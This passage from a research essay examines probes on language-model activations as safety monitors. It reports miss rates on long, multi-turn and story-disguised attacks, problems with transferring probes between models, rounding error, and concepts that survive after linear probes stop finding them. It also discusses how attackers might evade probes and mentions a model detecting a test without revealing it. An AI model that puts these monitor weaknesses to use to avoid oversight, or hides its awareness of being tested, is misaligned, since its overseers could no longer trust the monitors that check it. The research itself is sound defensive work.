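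The three-probe test should therefore include a small nonlinear probe in each subspace. Without one, the experimenter could conclude that information is missing when it is actually encoded as the product of two directions that later layers read strongly.

### How well probes work as monitors

Working monitors don't yet use channel structure, so a gain-weighted probe would have to beat their performance. The high-stakes probes of McKenzie and colleagues are a useful first baseline. Their best design was an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. They trained it on synthetic conversations, and as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where it would run improved it significantly. For the same amount of compute, sending the probe's uncertain cases to a language model gave better results than using either the probe or the language model alone.

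Google DeepMind has since put probes into its public Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) say the main difficulty is handling changes in the kind of input, especially its length. Their long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A probe that averages its scores over a prompt that long can miss a short attack. If 100 attack tokens each score 5 and the rest each score −0.1, the average is still about −0.1.

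Their chosen design averages scores over a sliding window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. The table shows the share of attacks each monitor missed. For the last column, a language model disguised each attack as part of a story.

| Monitor | Short prompts | Long prompts | Several turns | Disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
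| Chosen probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

Kramár and colleagues trained the chosen probe only on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. The probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3%, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. Passing the uncertain 8% of cases to Flash gave a slightly lower overall error than using Flash alone, though the error bars are wide. The overall error weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, so a monitor can score well and still miss over 40% of disguised attacks.

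Most of the improvement came from how the probe combines tokens, which no choice of subspace would provide. The two ideas could still be used together by projecting each token's activation onto the read subspace before applying the rest of the probe.

Another way to improve a probe is to change what the model is doing when the probe reads its activations. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a 29-token instruction after the user's message that told the model to classify the input. They read the activations at the end of the instruction and then discarded the instruction, so the model's reply didn't change. They trained probes on all but one of 13 datasets and tested them on the one left out.

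Asking for a "malicious" or "benign" label raised AUROC by 0.038 on average in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.032 in Gemma-4-12B, but by only 0.006 in Qwen3.5-9B, where the probes were already close to their ceiling. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" or "B" worked about equally well in Llama and Gemma. The form of a classification task therefore seems to make attacks easier to tell apart, even when the model isn't told what to look for. This counts against the explanation that preparing an answer moves information about malice into directions that later layers read. The real labels did help a probe catch more attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

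### Moving a probe to another model

Companies often replace their models, and a probe's weights are useless in a new model with different coordinates. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* proves that, under mild conditions, if two models always give identical output scores, an invertible linear map relates their final activations. If this map is $A$, a probe $w$ on the first model becomes $A^{-\top}w$ on the second. Real models differ in their outputs, so the theorem only gives a reason to hope that an approximate map exists.

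The paper's method for finding one stacks the weights of 11 probes into a matrix closely related to the gain matrix, and keeps only the directions to which at least one probe responds. It then uses unlabelled text to align those directions with a second model's activations. When probes trained on Qwen2.5-7B were transferred to Mistral-7B, the AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 for toxicity and from 0.97 to 0.67 for jailbreaks.

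The method also yields a coverage check: the share of a new probe's direction that lies within the span of the existing ones. A probe for privacy violations had a share of only 0.014. Its AUROC on Mistral was 0.68 when it was restricted to the covered directions, and 0.93 when the researchers aligned the models' full activations instead. They call such cases silent failures because the method gave no assurance that the transfer would work, but this probe did work with full alignment. A gain-weighted probe carries the same risk, since a subspace chosen for good reasons can still exclude a signal that transfers well.

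The researchers' results on synthetic data give some support for choosing directions based on what reads them. As they added irrelevant activity, transfer accuracy fell from 99.6% to 57.3% when they used the strongest principal components, but stayed above 99% when they used the directions their probes read.

Bakker and Louizos avoid fitting a map altogether. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), they run every model on the same few hundred reference texts, called anchors. They join the activations from all layers into one long vector and describe each new input by its angle to each anchor:

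$$s(u, v) = \arccos\left(\frac{u^{\top}v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}\right).$$

With 300 anchors, each input becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the size of the model. A probe trained on these lists from one model can be used on another without labels from the second model. The table gives the AUROC of such probes when trained on the model they monitor and when transferred from another.

| What the probe predicts | Same model | Transferred |
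|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Correct answer, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Unsafe reply, BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe reply, Toxic-chat | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Whether a mathematics solution will be correct | 0.818 | 0.780 |

Rotating the coordinates preserves the angles between vectors, but some other linear maps change them. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart, and stretching the second coordinate tenfold makes that 84 degrees. The internal representations of two models with identical outputs could differ by such a stretch, so the method relies on models arranging information in similar ways as well as computing similar things.

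Probes don't always transfer well between models. When Bakker and Louizos transferred the mathematics probe to GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open model, its AUROC was 0.52. A probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached about 0.78, so the model contained information that the transferred probe failed to detect. Losses from transfer were also larger at a fixed false-alarm rate of 10% than the AUROC figures suggest. However, in tests on two Qwen models, probes based on angles degraded less than ordinary ones after further training of the same model.

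### Rounding errors

An unchanged model produces slightly different activations depending on how many requests a computer processes together and how precisely it stores numbers. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes for sentiment and spam on three models and varied both settings. On activations from the end of the prompt, only 0.076% of the probes' verdicts changed.

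Once a model starts generating text, rounding can change which tokens it produces. In a common 16-bit format called bfloat16, changing the number of requests processed together led to a different token in 25% of cases by the twentieth token. The probes were stable when the text stayed the same. At most 0.15% of their verdicts changed where the tokens matched, compared with 12.9% where the tokens had diverged.

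These results may not hold for a probe that relies on directions along which activity varies little. In the small transformer that Emneby and colleagues studied, activity along the least-squares probe's direction had a standard deviation of about 0.0001. Storing a number between 1 and 2 in bfloat16 typically introduces an error of about 0.002, which would hide such a small signal. Khatri's probes rescaled their inputs and stopped training early, which probably limited this problem. Activity in the remainder may be faint, so anyone who trains a probe on it should check for rounding error.

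### When information leaves linear form

A concept can remain in a model after linear probes stop finding it, so an overseer who relies on those probes may wrongly conclude that it is gone. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They removed the linear trace of an image's background from one layer of a vision model. A new linear probe at that layer was close to chance, but a nonlinear probe still identified the background with an AUROC above 0.98. Within two layers, linear probes could identify it again.

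The removal made the average activation the same for both kinds of background, and a linear probe depends mostly on such averages. But the activations still varied around that average in a different pattern for each background, as in the example where $a$ and $b$ are equal or opposite. The next nonlinear layers could turn this difference back into a difference in averages. Jiang reports a milder version in networks that track nested brackets. A nonlinear probe beat a linear one by 6 percentage points in an early layer of one network, but by less than 1 point in the layers that mattered most.

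When a concept seems to have disappeared, a monitor should therefore check for it with a newly trained linear probe, a nonlinear probe at the same layer, and linear probes at several later layers. Fel and colleagues found that a new linear probe was enough in most of their settings, but they warn that models could store information in more complicated ways than those studied, for instance by spreading it over several token positions.

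Restricting a probe to the read subspace gives no protection here. The next layers have to read the hidden information to decode it, so it probably lies largely inside the read subspace, in a form that a linear probe there can't detect. The gain matrix shows which directions matter to later layers, but not how those layers combine them.

### What a restricted probe would miss

The main argument for a restricted probe is that training does little to keep a signal accurate if later layers barely read it. A restricted probe might also be harder to evade. If a probe relies on a direction that later layers barely read, an attacker who found a prompt that shifted activity along that direction could avoid detection and still get the harmful answer. To fool a restricted probe, the attacker would have to change something that later layers respond to, which might spoil the answer. Nobody has measured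 how much harder evasion would be, and prompts give attackers only indirect control over activations.

Restricting the probe also makes one kind of maintenance easier. After an update, an overseer can recompute the gain matrix from the new weights without any labelled examples. If $V_{\text{new}}$ spans the new read subspace, then

$$\frac{\lVert V_{\text{new}}^{\top}w\rVert^2}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

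is the share of the old probe's squared length that still lies inside it. A sharp drop would be a reason to retrain. A high value would be less informative, because earlier layers may have started writing the signal differently while later layers kept reading the same directions.

These probes can miss information that later layers don't read, such as a sign that the model has detected a test but isn't using this in its reply. If an intervention on that signal didn't change the reply, the result would even seem to justify leaving the signal out.

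Probes take little compute to run, so an overseer could run a read-subspace probe and a remainder probe together. Setting each to flag 0.5% of harmless inputs would keep the total at 1% or less. The remainder probe would need checking against fresh labelled examples more often. Each probe would also have a stricter threshold than if it had the whole 1%, so it would catch less. If the three-probe test found nothing useful in the remainder, the read-subspace probe should get the whole 1%.
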